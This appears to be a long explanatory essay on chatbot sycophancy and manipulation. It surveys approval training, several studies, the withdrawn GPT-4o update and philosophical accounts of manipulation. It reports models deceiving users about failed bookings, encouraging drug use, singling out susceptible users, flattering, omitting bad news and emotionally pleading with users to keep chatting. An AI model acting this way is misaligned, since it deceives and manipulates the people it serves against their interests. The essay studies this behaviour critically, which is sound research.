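Whether approval training would reward a behaviour is a separate question from where the behaviour came from. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the system's reward in training. They analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show the system's decisions, the features of the world that those decisions might affect, and the reward, with arrows running from causes to effects. If a path of arrows runs from a decision to the reward through some feature of the world, the system has an incentive to control that feature.

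A diagram for the café assistant, trained directly on users' clicks, would include this path:

reply → owner's opinion of the plan → thumbs-up

The owner's opinion lies on the path from the assistant's reply to its reward, so the assistant has an incentive to influence that opinion. The reply also affects whether the owner signs the lease, and therefore whether the café survives. But the owner clicks before any of this happens, so the café's fate can't affect the reward. The assistant therefore has no incentive to either save or waste the owner's money.

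When training uses a reward model, a program rather than a person scores the replies during reinforcement learning. People's opinions affect training earlier, when raters compare pairs of answers and are charmed by some of them. The reward model is trained on the raters' choices, so it tends to give higher scores to answers like the ones they preferred. A model can therefore learn to write replies that charm people before it has ever had a conversation with a user.

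A model may never act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including too little data, too little training and a model that isn't capable enough. The starting probability of each answer may be another reason. The formula for the best policy multiplies that probability, so a rare answer can stay fairly rare. If the assistant had begun by praising one plan in a million, even β = 0.1 would have raised that rate only to about one in 200. The model might also never have produced the praise during training, so there would have been nothing to reward.

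Developers can also cancel the incentive to flatter. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. For the café assistant it would be 0.85, equal to the advantage raters gave praise. The assistant would still praise 20% of the plans, because the penalty stops selection from adding flattery but does not remove the flattery the assistant had copied. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief only by omission.

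Incentives can become more worrying when the reward covers a longer period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts. If it maximises the total reward over many recommendations, it has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy later. It might get them addicted over a thousand posts, which it couldn't do with one. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for one reply can gain only from how its owner feels about that reply, but one rewarded for a year of conversations could gain by making the owner distrust other advisers, even if it lost a few good ratings at first.

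Measuring approval over a longer period could also encourage honesty. If the reward included the owner's opinion of the assistant a year later, after twelve payments of $6,000, mentioning the rent would probably earn a higher reward than praising the menu. That depends on whether the later ratings reflect how the advice turned out or only how attached the owner has become. The standard procedure compares one answer with another, so by itself it gives a model little incentive to build a user's attachment over months.

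### How developers train models now

Companies now have several alternatives to human approval. One is to write down principles and have an AI model judge which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic was already combining AI and human judgements in 2023. According to Sharma and colleagues, it trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Another alternative is to reward answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests.

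OLMo 3 shows how far a developer can go without human raters. Blank and colleagues report that its preference training used about 260,000 comparisons. In 125,000 of them, a large model's answer was automatically preferred to a small model's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were artificial conversations of several turns. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards came afterwards. The largest AI companies publish much less about their methods, though OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update confirms that the company was still training partly on clicks from ordinary users in 2025.

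Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the flattery, because the judge may share the tastes of the people whose ratings trained it. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged also made OLMo 3 more likely to give in to objections, though by less than half as much as the full set of comparisons did. Training with checkable rewards didn't remove the flattery either. Rewarding correct mathematical answers doesn't directly train a model to disagree with someone about politics. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during this stage of training, its largest increase on that test, whereas Blank and colleagues found that its tendency to give in to objections hardly changed.

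These methods partly apply to the café plan. A developer could plant errors in thousands of business plans and reward the model for finding them, which would give it a strong incentive to mention the rent. But there is no correct answer to check against when the question is whether the concept is charming. For questions like that, a developer still has to rely on a person's judgement, or on a model trained on such judgements.

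"Trained to please" is therefore an accurate description of part of a typical chatbot's training, though it applies to a model such as OLMo 3 mainly indirectly. The nearest human equivalent might be an apprentice to the consultant who lives by her ratings. He has never seen a rating, but he learned the job by copying her, so her clients' approval helps explain why he tells clients that their finances look carefully thought through.

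## What approval-trained models have been found to do to people

A chatbot can learn to please people without affecting them much, so researchers need to know both what a model learns when training rewards approval and how its replies affect the people who read them. They have mostly studied these separately, training small models on simulated users or testing finished chatbots on real people.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues in 2024 came closer to combining the two. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports its finding that training on human ratings could teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers were right. Real people judged the model's answers to questions about facts and computer code. The stakes were low, but the model did more than agree with what people already believed, because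 it misled them while they were judging whether it was right. Later experiments have looked at users rather than hired raters, and at decisions that matter more to them.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from a chatbot's users. Unlike hired raters, who usually judge a conversation from outside, users have often just told the chatbot a good deal about their lives. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with some safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained Llama on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

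The conversations came from four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. In the second, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

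Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage theft, violence and drug use. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It left out the drawbacks of harmful habits and agreed with users' political views, however extreme. The original model had often agreed with users about politics and had given some bad advice about habits, but had otherwise behaved well. Most of the change therefore came from training on ratings, not from copying human text. The same training had similar effects on several of Google's Gemma-2 models.

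All the users in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers also ran versions in which most users preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each user had a short background description, and those of the susceptible users presented them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the model also learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

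Approval training gives the highest reward to a model that gives each group of users what that group likes. An assistant trained this way might praise a café owner's plan if the owner sounds nervous and hopeful, but point out an error in the rent if the owner sounds like an accountant. An accountant who tested the assistant would find nothing wrong with it, because it would point out the error.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filtering worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed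 bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect the effects of the harmful training. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model treats everyone well.

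The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. In the smoking setting, for example, a user who took up the harmful habit had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The study shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real people give it. It also gives little reason to worry that rewarding a model over longer periods makes manipulation worse. Training on conversations of up to ten steps didn't produce much more harm than training on one or two, though the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

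### What flattery does to people's judgement

In a study of finished chatbots and real people, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

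The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' average as 48% above that. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts where readers had condemned the poster, so a ratio between the two rates would be meaningless.

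Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effect of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from one of those Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the difference in effect between endorsing and critical replies.

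| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, had the smallest effects, about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for repair. The repair ratings measured intentions, but people's writing changed as well. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement.

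Participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. They also trusted it more, by 6 to 8% for competence and 6 to 9% for integrity. A company that trained on these ratings would reward replies that make people less willing to apologise.

The main results include no direct test of whether participants noticed the sycophancy, but participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so at least some of them seem to have mistaken endorsement for an impartial opinion. Those who thought their adviser more objective were influenced more. People trusted a reply less when they knew an AI had written it than when they attributed it to a human, but it changed their judgement about as much.

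Every participant received advice, so the experiments can't show whether endorsement, criticism or both changed people's willingness to apologise. For example, participants might have rated their willingness at 4 on average before reading anything. If the average was 4 after endorsement and 4.5 after criticism, only the criticism had an effect. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

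In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with AI than without it, even though the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result beforehand, 82% had expected the chats to push people further apart.

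A version of the model instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't leave them significantly further apart than using no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the advice and allow for the flattery. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Choices moved closer together when the AI mentioned more facts and opposing arguments, and people who used AI less often, who may be less used to its flattery, benefited less.

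The two sets of results are compatible. A model can give an investor new information, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account and can add little besides a verdict. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The café owner's question is more like the investor's because the landlord's offer is in the document, but the assistant's reply includes none of that information, so even an owner who gave the praise no weight would not learn that the rent was wrong.

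### Models told to influence people

Unlike the chatbots in these experiments, the model in a Google DeepMind study had a hidden goal to promote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants could commit part of a real payment to their choice.

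A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one option. The researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other half. The experiment had no group in which Gemini answered questions as it normally would.

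A language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The second figure shows that a model pursuing a goal may use these tactics without being told to, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that has no such goal. Flattery wasn't among the eight tactics, so the check would probably have found no manipulation in the café assistant's reply.

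Telling Gemini to manipulate people rarely made it more effective. On public policy, Gemini changed people's views more than the cards did, both with and without manipulative instructions, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On finance, both versions did better than the cards on most measures, and the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views, while the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the cards or the other version did. People tended to be persuaded less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, but this may be because Gemini used those appeals more on people who were resisting.

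This makes it risky to judge a chatbot's effect on people by counting suspicious phrases. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the tactics and their effects separately. Their results also varied a great deal between countries and subjects. The experiment shows what Gemini could do when instructed, but not what training on approval leads a model to do without such instructions.

### The GPT-4o update

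The best-known case of approval training going wrong in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

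Besides rewarding the model for users' clicks, the update changed its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was generally true.

In its first statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account a few days later is more damaging, because it shows that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. After withdrawing the update, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release, and let volunteers try some new models earlier.

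The episode shows that a company can unintentionally make a widely used chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, and that users' approval may help hide the problem. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the clicks, since OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also didn't publish figures on how the update affected people's beliefs or decisions.

### Why tests of sycophancy disagree

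A company that wants to prevent another such release needs a reliable test, but existing tests can give opposite results. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that the SycEval test ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while the ELEPHANT test ranked Gemini as the least. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other because they measure different behaviors. SycEval measures whether a model changes its answer when a user disputes a fact, and ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

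Most research has looked at the failure that is easiest to score, which is a model openly giving in to a user's factual error. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered this, while only 11 covered models that carry on without correcting an error, as the café assistant does. In a survey of 106 experts, 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they often disagreed about which behaviours counted as sycophantic. They readily applied the word to unwarranted praise, but much less readily to a softer tone or the avoidance of criticism.

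Small changes in what the user says can reverse a ranking of models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whether the behaviour in 240 short moral stories was wrong. They then added one line from the user. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others questioned the answer without offering one. They compared each conversation with an identical one without the line to measure how often the line changed the model's verdict. Across ten of the models, how easily an opposing opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily a challenge did. The table shows the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of them.

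| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Anthropic says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's test, Sonnet 5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to change its answer when the user questioned it, but far more likely to do so when the user gave an opposing opinion. Both findings can be right if Anthropic measured something closer to the first behaviour. Opus 5 rarely changed its answer in either case, so the problem isn't equally bad in all recent models.

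Models are sometimes right to change their answers. When Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems instead of moral stories, one model reworked the problems under pressure and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. The models also gave way much more often on moral questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts. This suggests that sycophancy may be worst on questions of judgement, such as whether a café's concept is charming. But Yao and colleagues found that most of the smaller open models they tested gave up firm answers as readily as uncertain ones when the user suggested an alternative.

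It is equally hard to say whether models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. However, Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study in which the tendency to agree with users was one of three weaknesses that had worsened over the years. These studies may have measured different things, since rankings depend so much on the test.

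Real conversations are less artificial than these tests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Anthropic thinks pushback makes Claude more sycophantic, although part of the gap could come from the subject, since people push back most often about relationships, where Claude's rate is high anyway. A version of Claude scored the conversations, and the transcripts couldn't show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

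### What the behaviour reveals about aims

The evidence about behaviour and effects is fairly strong. Training on flawed feedback can teach a model to deceive people and to treat susceptible users differently. After a single conversation, people who talked to a flattering chatbot can be surer that they were right than people who talked to a critical one. But the experiments with ordinary chatbots measured only what the models wrote and how people responded, so they can't show whether a model was pursuing approval or only had a habit of flattery.

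Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of aims in their trained therapy model by letting it write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Quite often it also seemed willing to deceive users for their own supposed benefit, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. Training had rewarded only the model's replies, not its private reasoning.

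The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent. The written reasoning looks like a manipulator's plan, but it may not be what produced the reply. They compared the effect to motivated reasoning, in which people can build elaborate justifications for what they were already inclined to do. On that reading, the model would have given the harmful advice anyway, and training had made it more likely to use the user's welfare as an excuse.

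The different treatment of susceptible users is similarly ambiguous. The model may be deliberately singling them out as targets, or training may have linked certain words in a user's description to certain replies.

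## Whether the influence is of the manipulative kind

Most accounts of manipulation describe a kind of influence and add a requirement about the influencer's state of mind. We assume for now that a chatbot meets the state-of-mind requirement, so that we can examine its influence separately. Even if a model's aims stay unknown, anyone can read its replies and ask whether they affect people as manipulation does.

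The café assistant's reply mixes several behaviours, so it helps to separate them and add one that the reply lacks. The assistant gives unearned praise when it calls the finances carefully thought through. It agrees with a false claim if it says yes when the owner asks whether the rent comes to $24,000 a year. It leaves out bad news if it discusses the menu and never mentions the rent. It makes an emotional appeal if the owner wants to stop and ring the accountant, and the assistant replies that it will be lonely and that nobody else believes in the café as it does.

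None of this is coercion, because the owner can close the chat window. It isn't clearly rational persuasion either, though praise comes somewhat close, since a competent adviser's admiration is a reason to think well of a plan. But influence can be neither of these without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of smoking's effects, which may influence smokers without telling them anything new.

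### Influence the user can't see

*Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition works best for cases such as framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. They understand the number but don't notice that the wording affects their choice.

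Unearned praise is hidden in a similar way. The owner reads the praise but doesn't know that the assistant would have praised almost any plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler's version of the view counts influence as manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it. If the owner learned that the assistant praises 99 plans in 100, including those that lose money, the praise would lose most of its influence. An agreeable "yes" would also lose its influence if the owner knew that it depended on their stating the figure first. Leaving out bad news is the best hidden of the three, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

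The landlord's offer is in the same document, so the owner could find the error by comparing the two figures, but that would not reveal the influence. The assistant's silence would look like an honest mistake unless the owner could also see how it treats hundreds of other plans.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three authors, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The weakness here would be hope. Someone who has put their savings into a café badly wants the plan to be good, and an assistant that gives warmer feedback to hopeful owners exploits that hope.

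Emotional appeals to stay are mostly made openly, and open manipulation is the main counterexample to the account. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines that Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father objects to the cost, but he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. Barnhill also discusses Joel Rudinow's case, which is closer to a chatbot's appeal. A man is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife begins to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. Rudinow and Barnhill both regard this as manipulation although nothing is hidden. If they are right, an assistant could manipulate a user into staying even while announcing that it was trying to.

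Some defenders of the account reply that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. That reply doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants.

### Leading people astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that are relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should follow a person's judgement about what there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what is important. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. The account fits Shakespeare's Iago well, since he uses insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful,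 then stokes his jealousy until Othello kills her.

Noggle means the settings that the manipulator considers ideal, so applying his version requires knowing what the manipulator thinks. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards instead, so one can judge a chatbot's reply without deciding what, if anything, the chatbot thinks.

By these standards, unearned praise moves two levers, belief and emotion. The owner comes to believe that the finances are sound and feels confidence that the facts don't support. That feeling then makes the belief harder to correct, because an owner who is delighted with the plan is less likely to recheck the figures. Noggle borrows from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the idea that emotions limit which information a person takes into account.

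Emotional appeals fit the account too. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. An assistant does much the same when it tells an owner who is deciding whether to ring the accountant that it will be lonely, because its loneliness should count for little or nothing in that decision.

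Agreement and omission are harder to judge because Noggle adds in a footnote that manipulation has to aim at leaving people further from the ideal than they already were, and the owner had the rent wrong before the assistant saw the plan. If the owner was already certain of the figure, the assistant's "yes" changes nothing. But people who ask a question usually have some doubt, and a "yes" removes it.

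The effect of silence depends on what the owner asked for. If they wanted only a name for the café, saying nothing about the rent leaves their beliefs as they were. If they wanted a review of the plan, they will naturally take the absence of criticism to mean that the assistant found nothing seriously wrong. Noggle counts deliberate omissions as manipulation, and gives the example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes to overheads, including its administrators' large salaries.

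Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but narrows it. For her, manipulation makes people fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against their interests, or likely to be in the circumstances. She also excludes plain lying and simple intimidation. Flattery can easily meet this definition, since it plays on vanity, gullibility and perhaps insecurity. In her main example, which is fictional, Dick Cheney persuades an unsure George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq by telling him he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions.

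False agreement may not meet Barnhill's definition. If confirming the wrong rent is simply a lie, the definition excludes it, although talking warmly while avoiding the subject of the rent could still be manipulation. This is an odd result, and she admits that the exclusion is ad hoc. She suggests that lying may belong to the same core concept but is so common and distinctive that it has its own word. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people may argue past each other because they disagree about what both "manipulation" and "deception" mean. The warning applies to research on chatbots, because open agreement with a factual error is the kind of sycophancy that researchers have studied most.

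The trickery account also seems to miss some clear cases of manipulation. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. Mark is manipulating her, but if he means it, he needn't be giving her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, because she is right to be worried.

### Making refusal costly

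Mark's threat is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure that attaches bad consequences to refusing without making refusal unreasonable. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it because refusing would be awkward and might spoil their relationship.

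Of the four behaviours, only emotional appeals clearly work this way. An owner who has just heard that nobody else believes in the café may feel disloyal for leaving the conversation. The pressure is slight, and the owner can close the window, but the patient could have refused the drug too. Praise, agreement and silence make a conversation more comfortable. Over months, they might make a user reluctant to contradict a kind assistant, but that pressure would be a side effect.

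Not all manipulation is pressure, because someone can misdirect another person without pressuring them. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation. Rudinow, for example, defines manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. An "either trickery or pressure" definition could cover all four behaviours, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two different things.

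### One kind of mistake, or many features

Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) covers flattery and charm offensives along with gaslighting and nagging. His Mistake Account holds that all manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery gets them to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement (akrasia).

Suppose the owner has decided to ring the accountant before the office closes. The assistant says it will be lonely, and the owner keeps typing for another hour while thinking they ought to stop. This is akrasia, so the Mistake Account counts the appeal as manipulation. It wouldn't count the appeal if the owner reconsidered and sensibly decided the accountant could wait, unless the appeal also made them feel guilty for no good reason. The account treats the other three behaviours much as the trickery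 account does, and its definition doesn't exclude lies.

Its weak point is the claim that pressure works through akrasia (acting against one's better judgment), which the philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned. Carola may judge that eating a bad lunch is the best thing to do if it stops her husband from hurting himself. Parents may likewise buy the phone because they have correctly concluded that peace is worth the price.

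Cohen gives up on a strict definition. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, one that people apply on the basis of many criteria, none of them necessary. The more of the criteria an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. Cohen gives ten. Two concern the kind and strength of the influencer's intention, and two more concern whether the influence serves the influencer and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. The remaining six depend less on the influencer:

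- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- how little influence people would expect in the situation

In Cohen's view, to see something as manipulation is to see the target as being worked like a machine.

If the owner has asked for an assessment, unearned praise plausibly meets all six. It plays on the owner's hopes, it is opaque, it can lead to a ruinous lease, and people who ask for an assessment don't expect a sales pitch. Emotional appeals are more transparent, but they exploit sympathy more directly, and few people expect software to plead with them. False agreement and omission are opaque and may do as much damage, but they needn't play on the owner's feelings. This scoring is only a guide, since Cohen thinks people perceive manipulation much as they see a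 family resemblance, rather than by adding up points.

Counterexamples can't refute the cluster view in the usual way, because it sets no condition that they could violate. Barnhill, who finds a similar view tempting, jokes that she will retreat to it once people have raised seventeen counterexamples to her own. But the cluster view offers little help when two people disagree about a borderline reply. It is also very broad. Cohen counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there can't be one moral reason against all of them.

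Philosophers are still arguing about this. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other, and said four other philosophers would comment in March 2027.

### How the four behaviours come out

The table shows whether each behaviour counts as manipulative under each account, assuming that the chatbot meets any requirement the account has about the influencer's mind. "Trickery" covers both Noggle's early account and Barnhill's revision.

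| Behaviour | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Mistake Account | Cluster view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned praise | Yes, if the user takes it as a real assessment | Yes | No | Yes | Close to a typical case |
| Agreeing with a false claim | Yes | Disputed, because Barnhill excludes plain lies | No | Yes, if it adds to the user's confidence | Less typical |
| Leaving out bad news | Yes, if the user relies on the assistant to find problems | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes, on the same condition | Less typical |
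| Emotional appeals to keep a user talking | Usually not | Yes, if they cause unwarranted guilt or sympathy | Yes | Yes, if the user stays against their better judgement or out of unwarranted guilt | Close to a typical case |

Unearned praise and emotional appeals are the strongest candidates for manipulation, since each qualifies on four of the five accounts. Leaving out bad news qualifies on nearly as many when the user has asked for a review, but on few when the user hasn't. Agreeing with a false claim is the weakest candidate, though it can do as much damage to a café as flattery can.

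These verdicts don't match what researchers call sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction the user needed. An assistant that pleads with someone not to leave may meet none of these conditions, because it needn't endorse anything the user thinks. A company could therefore eliminate sycophancy by this definition and still have a manipulative chatbot.

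In a more recent chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill suggests that we can make progress without agreeing on a definition if we find out which feature of an influence leads people to call it manipulative, then ask whether that feature is a problem. The feature is confidence that the facts don't support in the case of unearned praise, and the use of someone's sympathy against their own plans in the case of emotional appeals. A developer would need a different test for each.

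### Flattery that is true, requested or expected

Suppose the menu really is excellent, the assistant says so, and the owner enjoys hearing it. Li and colleagues judge whether a reply has sacrificed accuracy or a needed correction by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Such an adviser would have praised the menu too. The owner's belief is true and the pleasure is deserved, so nothing is wrong with the reply on the trickery and mistake accounts.

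Only under the hidden-influence account might this still be manipulation, because the owner doesn't know that a bad menu would have received the same compliment. Klenk describes a similar human case, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers this manipulation. If it is, the fault is in how the politician chose the arguments, since the voters were right to accept them.

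Even true praise can do harm by making the rest of the reply seem more credible. In Barnhill's comparison, baking cookies before showing buyers round your house is manipulation, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery window isn't, because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house and a good reason to buy a cookie. Similarly, an assistant's warmth is a good reason to enjoy talking to it but a poor reason to trust its view of the rent.

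The situation changes more when the user asks for encouragement, as when the owner signed the lease a month ago, opens tomorrow and wants a pep talk. The owner knows what kind of reply to expect, so little is hidden, and a pep talk may even bring their feelings closer to the facts. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". One of his examples is describing starving children vividly enough that the listener gives their suffering its proper weight. Encouragement works in the same way if the owner is more frightened than the facts warrant.

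The same pep talk is much harder to defend before the owner has signed. Someone who asks for encouragement has agreed to hear the good side of the plan, but hasn't agreed to not be told about a mistake that would cost $48,000 a year. A good adviser would encourage the owner and also mention the rent.

Finally, many users already know that chatbots flatter people. On Strudler's version of hidden influence, this awareness should remove the manipulation, and it partly does, since users can discount the praise. But knowing that chatbots flatter doesn't tell the owner which compliments are flattery. If they ignore all praise, they lose the part that was deserved. Ignoring only what sounds excessive still leaves them believing the more measured compliments.

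Awareness gives even less protection against emotional appeals. Noggle points out that people can know someone is playing on their emotions and give in anyway, as Janice does when she cancels her trip.

If users fully discounted flattery, it would have no effect on them. It could still be manipulative on Noggle's early account, which defines manipulative action as an attempt. Barnhill uses "manipulate" only for attempts that succeed, so in her terms an assistant whose praise nobody believes may be trying to manipulate people, but it hasn't manipulated anyone.

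## Whether manipulation needs intention, and whether a model can have one

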